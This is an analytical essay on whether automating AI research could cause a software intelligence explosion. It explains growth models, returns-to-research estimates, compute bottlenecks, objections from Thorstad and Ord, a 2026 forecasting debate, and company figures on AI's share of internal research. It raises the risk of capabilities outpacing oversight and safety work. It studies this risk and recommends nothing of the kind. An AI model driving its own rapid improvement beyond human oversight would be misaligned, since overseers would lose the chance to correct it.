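If the state of AI technology drives the loop, no machine has to improve itself. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI development as a collection of services that each do a limited job, such as interpreting what a client wants, suggesting a design, testing a system or monitoring it in use. As AI takes over more of these jobs, the services produce new ones faster, including new services for AI development. Drexler calls the improvement "systemic, not internal to distinct systems or agents".

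A translation service, for example, only translates text. A separate development service, with far more data and computing power, builds the translator's replacement. Neither service rewrites itself, and the translator doesn't need an AI developer's skills.

Drexler concludes that general-purpose agents that transform themselves have no natural role in this process. In his view, they would be harder to build than the services, and by the time anyone could build one, the services could already do what people wanted it for. He treats general intelligence as the ability to develop new capabilities, which the whole collection of services can have even if no single service does. AI companies have since departed from this picture by using a few general-purpose language models to provide many different services, but they still mostly keep development separate from use.

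In 2019 Drexler expected AI research to depend on human insight for some time, especially for fundamental innovations and for deciding which kinds of design to search. But he thought automating narrow, routine work could greatly speed up the testing of human ideas.

This version of the argument doesn't require a measure of intelligence, but it doesn't include any other measure either, so we can't use it to determine whether progress would keep accelerating or just be faster than before.

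### From research labour to a growth exponent

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from AI that can do every task in AI research and a fixed stock of chips. Only software can then improve, which includes the model's design, training method and data, as well as the prompts and tools around the model. If progress accelerates under these conditions, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

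Their toy model measures progress in papers. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings take:

| | Fizzle | Boundary | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed for each doubling | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
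| AI researchers at work | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Months taken | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |
| Returns to research | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |
| Growth exponent | 0.42 | 1 | 1.42 |

Discoveries get harder in all three columns, but in the last column their difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce. If that pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would be complete after eight months.

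The general version uses an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 theory of growth. Let A be software efficiency and L the amount of research labour:

rate of change of A = constant × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The term λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The term β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

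When people do the research, L depends on hiring. When AI does it, L is computing power, C, times efficiency:

L = C × A

Putting this into the first equation gives

rate of change of A = constant × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the growth equation again, with a growth exponent of 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because each doubling of efficiency multiplies the research effort's effect by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next doubling by 2^β. In this model, a single doubling of the number of chips would make everything happen faster, but it couldn't make progress accelerate if λ were less than β.

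Papers on this subject define r differently. Ord uses it for the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Forethought and most of the papers that estimate returns to research use it for λ ÷ β. The two are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the boundary, but they differ elsewhere, as the last two rows of the table show.

Returns to research also don't determine the growth exponent. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, returns are 2 and the exponent is 1.5. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, returns are still 2 but the exponent is only 1.25. Each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before in the first case and 84% in the second. So we can use an estimate of returns to work out whether progress would accelerate, but not how sharply.

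### Estimates of returns to research

Researchers can estimate returns using data on past human research. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys the methods. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, returns are 2. Other methods fit the equation to the whole history, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps, and some add prior assumptions where data are scarce.

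Efficiency here means how little computing power, or in some cases data, a program needs to reach a fixed standard. For example, OpenAI found that training an image-recognition system to a given accuracy took 44 times less computing power in 2019 than in 2012. For research effort, the usual stand-in is the number of researchers in the field. Forethought collects these central estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

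| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (solving logical formulas) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, a ratio of about 4. But nearly half the classes had hardly improved at all, so a slightly different sample could have put the median near zero.

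Computer vision is the field in the table closest to current AI, and its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both a fizzle and an explosion. Forethought mentions a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI suggesting that returns for language models are at least as high. The computer vision estimate also doesn't quite match the loop, because it concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that the chips can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.

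Erdil and colleagues give reasons to think the true uncertainty is wider than such ranges suggest. One is that nobody knows which people to count as contributing to progress. Suppose that chess programs become 30% more efficient each year. If we count only the people working on the leading programs, and their number grows by 40% a year, returns are 0.75. If we count everyone in the world who writes game-playing programs, and their number grows by 20% a year, returns are 1.5, which is on the other side of the boundary.

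Counting people also leaves out the technology they borrow from other fields and the computing power they use. The chess program Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, a technology developed mostly by people outside chess. In AI, some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from a growing supply of computing power for experiments.

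Erdil and colleagues often can't find any measure of research effort that predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This can happen even if research drives progress, because effort and efficiency both tend to grow fairly steadily, and two steady trends contain little information about how one affects the other. The data alone therefore can't show whether returns are above or below 1.

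The choice of scale matters too. Erdil and colleagues recommend measuring progress on a scale where exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth. By that rule, computing power saved is a better measure of progress in chess than Elo ratings, which have risen roughly in a straight line. This convention is sensible, but it means the scale is chosen to suit the equation, so we can't treat the equation's good fit as a discovery.

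Forethought first raises the estimate for two reasons. Better prompts, tools and methods of running models multiply the gains from better training, which might double the estimate. New capabilities, which the efficiency figures mostly miss, might also double it. Forethought's best guess is then 1 to 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, whereas researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not. Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and a factor of two is more than enough to move the computer vision estimate across the boundary.

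Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turn such figures into a forecast. They imagine AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Three quantities then drive the result:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
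- Returns to research start between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and fall to zero as software approaches its limits.
- Those limits lie 6 to 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of the first such systems.

They estimate a 60% chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of AI progress, at the recent overall rate, into less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year at about 20%. Thirty years' progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works, or enormous room for improvement.

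Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. Their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up follows almost entirely from the range they chose for returns. They spread probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, and 58% of it lies above 1. If both ends of the range were a quarter lower, that share would be 45%. The third quantity is even less certain. They estimate that four factors of ten would make training as efficient as human learning, and the rest of the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

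### Whether twice as many copies do twice the research

The step L = C × A treats AI researchers as interchangeable, so if the chips can run twice as many copies, research labour doubles. Critics have attacked this step in particular.

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, one of the philosophers who suggested the word "supercapability", has defended the step in a paper with Davidson and in discussions of it. One critic objected that doubling a language model's computing power doesn't make its answers twice as good. Each equal gain in accuracy tends to require multiplying the computing power. Unlike a new human researcher, a new copy of an AI also brings no training or ideas that the first copy lacked.

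Kirk-Giannini replied that the figures on accuracy concern extra effort on a single task, whereas copies can work on many tasks at once. He also asked the critic to imagine a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher at a leading company. Her copies would start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. If the company instead hired more people, it would draw on a limited pool, and each new hire would on average be less able than the last. He therefore thinks labour grows roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

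The critic accepted this for a few copies of Ava but not for a whole company of them. The copies would all share her blind spots, and much scientific progress has come from collaboration and fierce disagreement between people who think differently.

Suppose that doubling the number of copies multiplies useful labour by 2^γ (gamma), so that γ is 1 if Kirk-Giannini is right. Acceleration then requires γ × λ to exceed β. If λ ÷ β is 1.4, the computer vision estimate, γ has to be above about 0.71, which means that twice as many copies must do at least 64% more research. If λ ÷ β is only 1.1, they must do at least 88% more. A moderate loss from shared blind spots could therefore be enough to stop the acceleration, so the critic doesn't have to show that extra copies are worthless.

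Kirk-Giannini has the stronger argument about parallel tasks. AI research includes many tasks that different copies can do independently, such as testing thousands of small changes to a training method. The critic's point is stronger when it comes to choosing a research direction, because a million copies with the same mistaken hunch could waste most of their effort on it. Companies could reduce this problem by training different models or giving copies different experience, though that would use some of the computing power.

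In human research, λ itself seems to be well below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite an analysis of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort. Returns may diminish less for AI, since some of the human loss presumably comes from slow communication and hiring less able people. They could also diminish more, because no human field has ever had to coordinate a workforce that doubles every month.

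Researchers can also make one another *more* productive. In one case Ord considers, each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, so going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles it. If discoveries did not get harder, growth would be faster than exponential but would not reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks that even slight duplication of work, or a slight increase in the difficulty of discoveries, could cancel this effect.

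### What efficiency leaves out

The restated argument avoids much of what made Good's version controversial. It doesn't require a ranking of minds, and the quantity that raises itself is software efficiency, which takes the place of Chalmers's G and is measured on a ratio scale.

But in the toy model, the chips only run more AI researchers, and none of them ever becomes better at research. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion, and a further step is needed to get from it to Good's conclusion.

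Forethought makes the connection by converting capability into efficiency. An improvement in capability counts as a doubling of software if it raises the AI's cognitive output by as much as doubling efficiency would. For example, a new model that debugs programs as well as two copies of the old one counts as one doubling. The conversion works as long as some number of old copies can match one new copy.

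A new model can't be measured in copies of an old one if it can do something that no number of those copies could do. If ten thousand copies of a model would never think of a certain training method, and a better model thinks of it in a day, no number of copies matches the better model on that task. One could still average over all the tasks in AI research, but the average would depend on how much each task counts, so the problem of weighing one ability against another returns, though within a single field.

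A company that halves the cost of training can use the saving to train a larger model, and larger models have usually been more capable. Researchers combine the amount of compute and the efficiency of its use into one measure, effective compute. Efficiency gains can therefore become capability gains, as long as the relation between effective compute and performance holds.

Davidson and Houlden use this relation to describe what a million-fold increase in effective compute might do. A company would start with 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. It would end up with 30 million far more capable researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. The gap between one of them and the best human expert would be about three times the gap between the best expert and a typical one.

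The figure for capability is harder to interpret than those for number and speed. It comes from a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt about how far a million-fold increase would raise a system's rank within a profession. Davidson and Houlden take the typical expert at a leading AI company to be about the thousandth best in the world, so the step from typical to best is a thousandfold improvement in rank. Greenblatt's guess is a hundred-million-fold improvement, which is 2.7 such steps. But ranks end at first place, and nobody has been a step or two above the best researcher, so we don't know what a system there could do or whether the steps stay the same size.

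The argument needs something like a concept of intelligence again when Davidson and Houlden say that the loop ends with superintelligent researchers and not only with a great many good ones. A company can run the loop without that concept, and Forethought can work out whether the loop accelerates without it.

### Whether "all AI research" requires general ability

The restated argument may also require generality again, because of how it defines the starting point. For the equation to apply in its pure form, AI has to do every task in AI research. Forethought's standard is a system that could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Besides writing programs, these workers decide which of a hundred ideas deserves a large experiment, plan projects that last for months, notice when a surprising result is a mistake, and manage other researchers.

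These look like general skills. Someone who can divide a limited budget among uncertain projects in one field can often learn to do it in another, and a machine that could manage thousands of copies of itself might also be able to run a company. If so, a system that met the standard would be close to what most people mean by general intelligence, and it would be misleading to say that the argument doesn't need general intelligence. In the toy model, Eth and Davidson call each AI researcher an "AGI", an artificial general intelligence, though they only require it to do every task in software research.

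Drexler offers two reasons for doubt. First, broad knowledge doesn't imply broad ability. A translation system could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history but use it only to translate. Similarly, an AI research manager may need to know a great deal about how people organise work without being good at organising a hospital. Second, different services can do different tasks. One might propose experiments, another run them, and a third coordinate the others.

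Coordination is the hardest of these to keep narrow. The coordinating service has to recognise when another service has failed, which takes some understanding of what that service does. But it still only has to understand the fields involved in AI research. Judging whether a new training method works means comparing test scores and costs, which doesn't require skill at diplomacy.

Research judgement might also look more general than it is because people usually supervise only a few dozen large projects in a career, so they have to rely on general good sense. An AI could learn from the results of a million small experiments, and what it learned might be specific to training neural networks.

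So the starting point requires AI that is much more general than a Go program, but it is still a list of tasks, and the list is shorter than the one in Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. AI has to do every task on the list, though, because any task left to people could delay the rest. How general AI has to be therefore depends partly on how much the last few tasks matter.

### The weak and strong singularity hypotheses

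Many objections to an intelligence explosion concern sustained acceleration. Thorstad, for instance, criticises the hypothesis that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which would cause a fundamental break in human history.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply by distinguishing a strong hypothesis from a weak one. Both predict a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, but the strong hypothesis relies on strong assumptions about growth that the weak one doesn't need. They argue that the weak hypothesis has much better support and faces weaker objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong hypothesis, partly with the evidence on returns to research.

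Forethought gives a numerical example of how far software could progress without accelerating. In it, software doubles in the first month after full automation, and returns to research are 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress fizzles, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in under a year. By comparison, Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute, including the gains from new chips, has recently grown about tenfold a year. If returns were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the last, and the equation would give infinite progress in less than three months.

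A fizzle of that kind could still be dangerous. Ord points out that automated research would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, a company's deliberation or society's ability to respond. It could also make the jump from one model to the next so large that people miss the chance to learn from problems in intermediate models. Neither danger requires a growth exponent above 1.

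The weak hypothesis does depend on the first month. In the example, progress starts fast because of an assumption that AI has taken over all the research and that this makes software progress several times faster than with human researchers. A sceptic who accepts every estimate of returns can still reject that assumption. The weak hypothesis also supports a weaker conclusion than Good's, because progress slows substantially after the first year. Whether a 30-fold improvement would leave human intelligence "far behind" depends on how much those five doublings increase capability, which we can't determine from efficiency figures alone.

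## Bottlenecks that a growing research ability does not remove

Even the weak hypothesis assumes that AI researchers will speed up software progress several times over once they take charge of it. But AI research needs chips for experiments, data for training and months of calendar time for the largest training runs, and more thinking doesn't directly supply any of these. A million AI researchers might not achieve the assumed speedup if they spend most of their time waiting.

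### Why one slow step limits the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on thinking and programming and 10 on experiments. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up the thinking and programming while the experiments take as long as before.

| Speed-up in thinking and programming | Days for the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 2 times | 55 | 1.8 |
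| 10 times | 19 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Instantaneous | 10 | 10 |

Going from 100 times faster to instantaneous saves less than a day. Thorstad takes this arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues and applies it to the processes that make up an algorithm. If engineers could make nine tenths of them as fast as they liked, the algorithm would become only ten times faster. He concludes that one step that is hard to speed up is enough to slow self-improvement down.

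Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would still bring many of the same dangers, even though progress wouldn't keep accelerating. So the arithmetic is a stronger argument against endless acceleration than against a period of very fast progress, unless the slow step takes up much more of the work. If experiments took 50 of the 100 days, for example, the limit would be a factor of two.

### When labour can stand in for compute

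In practice, a team that is short of chips can choose its experiments more carefully or run smaller ones, but the example assumes it can't. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, as with butter and oil for frying, and complements if it can't, as with bicycle frames and wheels.

Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists describe where with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into a standard formula for the research effort F that a company gets from its research compute K and its research labour L:

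F = [w × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^w × L^(1−w). The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows, compute stays fixed, and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
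| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. Effort has no ceiling if σ is above 1, and it grows almost in proportion to labour once labour is plentiful. But a σ slightly below 1 can make little practical difference for a long time. If σ is 0.9, a company could raise its research effort 88-fold on the same chips and still be far from the ceiling.

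Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for an explosion in a loop that runs on software alone. If σ is above 1, λ (the gain from adding researchers) must exceed β (the rate at which ideas get harder to find), just as when labour is the only input. If σ is 1, only labour's share counts, so (1 − w) × λ must exceed β. With equal weights, this halves the returns to research. The computer vision estimate then falls from 1.4 to 0.7, below the 1 needed for an explosion, and progress slows.

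If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and growth can explode only if β is negative, meaning ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion by themselves.

### Two estimates from the same companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. During that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to cheaper compute by buying so much more that its share of their spending rises, compute and labour are substitutes. Compute's share did rise in these data, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58.

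But a small experiment may not reliably show how a method performs in the largest models, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu replace raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the frontier. This number is the company's research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its main models. Each unit of compute got cheaper, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate is now −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

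The same 27 observations either allow for a software intelligence explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on what counts as an input. The first version, which uses raw compute, has better data. But adjusting for the size of the main models completely changes the estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right input.

The second version has a more basic weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show how companies changed that number as prices changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

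The figure of 2.58 isn't very secure either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.67, so values below 1 are quite possible. Using another method of calculating compute prices lowers it to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but 0.89 is below the boundary of 1, though too close to tell apart from it. The staff numbers also include people who don't do research, and much of the pay data comes from job advertisements and salary websites.

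The choice between the two versions depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and on whether AI researchers would keep getting better at predicting them. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. That one-off gain doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but continuing improvement in prediction could, because a fixed stock of chips would then support a growing number of useful experiments.

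Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, describes methods that work well only at large scale. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Another is mixture of experts, in which each input passes through only part of the network. AI researchers with small experiment budgets could have tried either method and rejected it.

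A direct test would be to try each of several hundred proposed changes to a training method at small and large scale and compare the results. AI companies probably have much of this data already, and Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making such data public. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of compute and measure each team's progress.

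### Automating the work that is left

The slow step may also be work that people still do because AI can't. A growing research ability can remove this kind of bottleneck. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues give this answer to the bottleneck objection in their network model, and it holds provided that AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

If people do 10% of the work at their usual pace, research can become at most ten times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly. The limit rises to 20 times at 5% and 100 times at 1%, but discoveries also get harder as software improves. If each doubling of software would take 41% longer than the last at a constant pace of research (β = 0.5), progress accelerates only if each doubling lets AI take over more than 29% of the remaining human work. The human share then has to fall from 10% to below 7.1%, then below 5%, and so on. If the human share instead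 halved every year regardless of software progress, growth would settle into a fast but steady exponential.

This condition is demanding because companies presumably automate the easiest tasks first. The last 1% might include deciding whether a very expensive experiment is worth running, and another doubling of software might not help much with that. But the list of tasks is finite, and once AI can do the last one, this kind of bottleneck disappears.

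Automation can't remove the need for experiments in the same way. If an experiment occupies 1,000 chips for a month, replacing the human researcher with an AI doesn't replace the chips. A better researcher might design a smaller experiment or do without one, and σ measures how far this substitution can go.

### Harder discoveries, physical limits and slow gains in performance

Thorstad has several other reasons for doubting that acceleration would last. He thinks that anyone who predicts lasting acceleration needs unusually strong evidence, because fast growth tends to slow down. In 1960, a model of world population extrapolated its accelerating growth to an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

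Thorstad also argues that discoveries get harder, whether people or machines look for them, because any sensible search finds the easy ones first. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Keeping Moore's law going (a doubling of transistors on a chip every two years) took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971.

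These figures are good evidence that β is above zero, but models of a software intelligence explosion already assume that. The figures don't show that β is greater than λ, and the chip example suggests that β is less than λ for chips. In those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. That is about five doublings of the result for each doubling of effort, the same returns that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues use for chips. Research productivity can therefore fall a long way while returns stay well above 1.

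The physical limits Thorstad describes constrain chips more than software. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely makes circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Ord adds that even a perfect silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, so progress could continue with another technology, although switching takes time.

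A loop that improves only software avoids these limits, but software must also have limits, and nobody knows where they are. One estimate, extrapolated from the best balance between model size and training data in current language models, implies that an ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. In the Forethought discussion, Tillman gives reasons to doubt this estimate.

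Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power rose exponentially while performance rose linearly at best. He also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those 50 years. He says anyone who believes this should explain what "intelligent" means here, and why that kind of intelligence would bring a proportional ability to design machines or any extraordinary powers.

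This is Thorstad's only objection that depends on intelligence being the quantity that grows. It also depends on the scale, because progress in chess looks linear when measured in Elo ratings. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon is now such a measure, though Ord's reasons for distrusting it as a measure of intelligence still apply.

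The objections about harder discoveries, bottlenecks and physical limits apply equally to a loop in software efficiency, which doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence. The objection about performance affects what that loop produces but not whether it accelerates, because the loop can run on growth in the number of AI researchers alone. The result might be an enormous number of good researchers, none of them far more capable than people.

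### How long each round takes

Experiments and training runs also take time, the generation time that the growth equations leave out. Ord gives each round of the loop its own gain and its own length, and proves that capability becomes infinite by a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds, continued forever, add up to a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps.
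- The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

The first condition is necessary because finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish before a definite date, and capability passes every level by then.

The table compares two systems that both start with a capability of 2. The first squares its capability in every round, but each round takes two years. The second adds only 1 per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before.

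| Round | Fixed rounds: finished after | Capability | Halving rounds: finished after | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 4 | 2 years | 3 |
| 2 | 4 years | 16 | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 years | 256 | 3.5 years | 5 |
| 4 | 8 years | 65,536 | 3.75 years | 6 |
| 10 | 20 years | a number with 309 digits | 3.996 years | 12 |

The first system becomes extremely large but is always finite. The second goes to infinity at the end of the fourth year, but it has only reached 12 when 34 hours are left, so the infinitely many remaining rounds have to fit into those 34 hours.

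Charts of doubling times don't show which of these two kinds of growth is occurring. The first system doubles once in its first round, twice in its second, four times in its third and eight times in its fourth. Its average doubling time therefore falls from two years to one year, then to six months and three months. The simple equation with a growth exponent of 2 produces the same sequence but, unlike the first system, reaches infinity in a finite time.

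The rounds also have to shorten fast enough for their total time to stay finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that it isn't enough for the tenth generation of machines to be ten times as fast as the first and the hundredth a hundred times as fast. If the first round takes a year, the later ones take 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If the tenth generation is instead a hundred times as fast and the hundredth ten thousand times, all the rounds together take about 1.64 years.

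Exceeding one of Ord's conditions, by however much, does not make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, A does not become infinite in finite time. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A, it does, but only after about a century, so reaching infinity in finite time does not guarantee speed.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the length of a round arbitrarily close to zero. This limit is no reason to expect slow progress, as the first system shows. The theorem also gives researchers a reason to measure the length of a round, which they can do in days whatever scale they choose for capability. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report this length for the main phases of training.

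### The debate of November 2026

People who know the evidence well disagree about how much weight to give these obstacles. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spoke to Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher and lead author on *Estimating Idea Production*, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

Erdil thinks their main disagreement is whether better software alone, with roughly fixed data from outside, could sustain progress through many orders of magnitude before it stalls. That might mean ten years of progress in six months. Erdil says the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability, and he puts it at 10 to 20% within three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

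Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, and that progress will probably then accelerate a great deal. He expects that acceleration to remove current weaknesses fairly quickly, such as the large amount of data AI systems need to learn something.

Each forecast combines the chance that AI takes over all the research in time with the chance that progress then accelerates. Someone who gives each step 40% gets 16% overall, while someone who gives each 75% gets 56%. A moderate disagreement about each step is therefore enough to explain the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts, which they agreed wasn't huge. The conflicting estimates of σ support Erdil's complaint about the evidence, but such weak evidence doesn't justify confidence that compute *will* be a bottleneck either.

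Patel has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), addresses two possible bottlenecks, one of which is measurement. Cindy Wu had objected that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat on. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

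The other bottleneck is data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared the training datasets and model designs of 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. The public datasets had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter text and to generate artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. If so, research labour can replace some of the missing data. But filtering can't recover what nobody wrote down, and Ord lists knowledge that is hard to put into words among the things that could stop an intelligence explosion early.

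Some of the disagreement should be settled soon. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

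## Measurements of how far AI now speeds up AI research

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about research that AI has yet to take over, but AI already does a good deal of it, and several companies have begun to publish figures. These figures measure four different things:

1. the share of research tasks that AI does
2. how much each researcher produces
3. how fast AI systems improve overall
4. whether that pace rises as the systems get better

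The only way to test whether AI research ability amplifies itself is to check whether the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on some index, and 30 points a year once its researchers start using AI agents. If the gain stays at 30 while the agents keep improving, AI has made research faster but progress isn't accelerating. If the gain rises from 30 to 45 to 70, AI research ability may be amplifying itself, provided nothing else, such as a bigger budget for chips, explains the rise. A company could also automate many tasks, or produce far more code, with hardly any effect on the pace of progress.

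### Tasks, running time and code

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and documents and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise.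 AI collaborated on or led over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Claude was therefore rating its own contribution. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change, because a task counts only once AI leads it rather than collaborates on it, and a long, gradual improvement could bring many tasks to that point within the same few months. A share of tasks also doesn't measure a speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

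OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run AI agents, according to Fortune (2026). Patel notes that the heaviest tenth of users went from around $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI also converts its agents' running time into eight-hour workdays, so an agent that spends 24 hours on a bad idea counts as three workdays. The Rundown AI points out that this conversion doesn't measure useful research.

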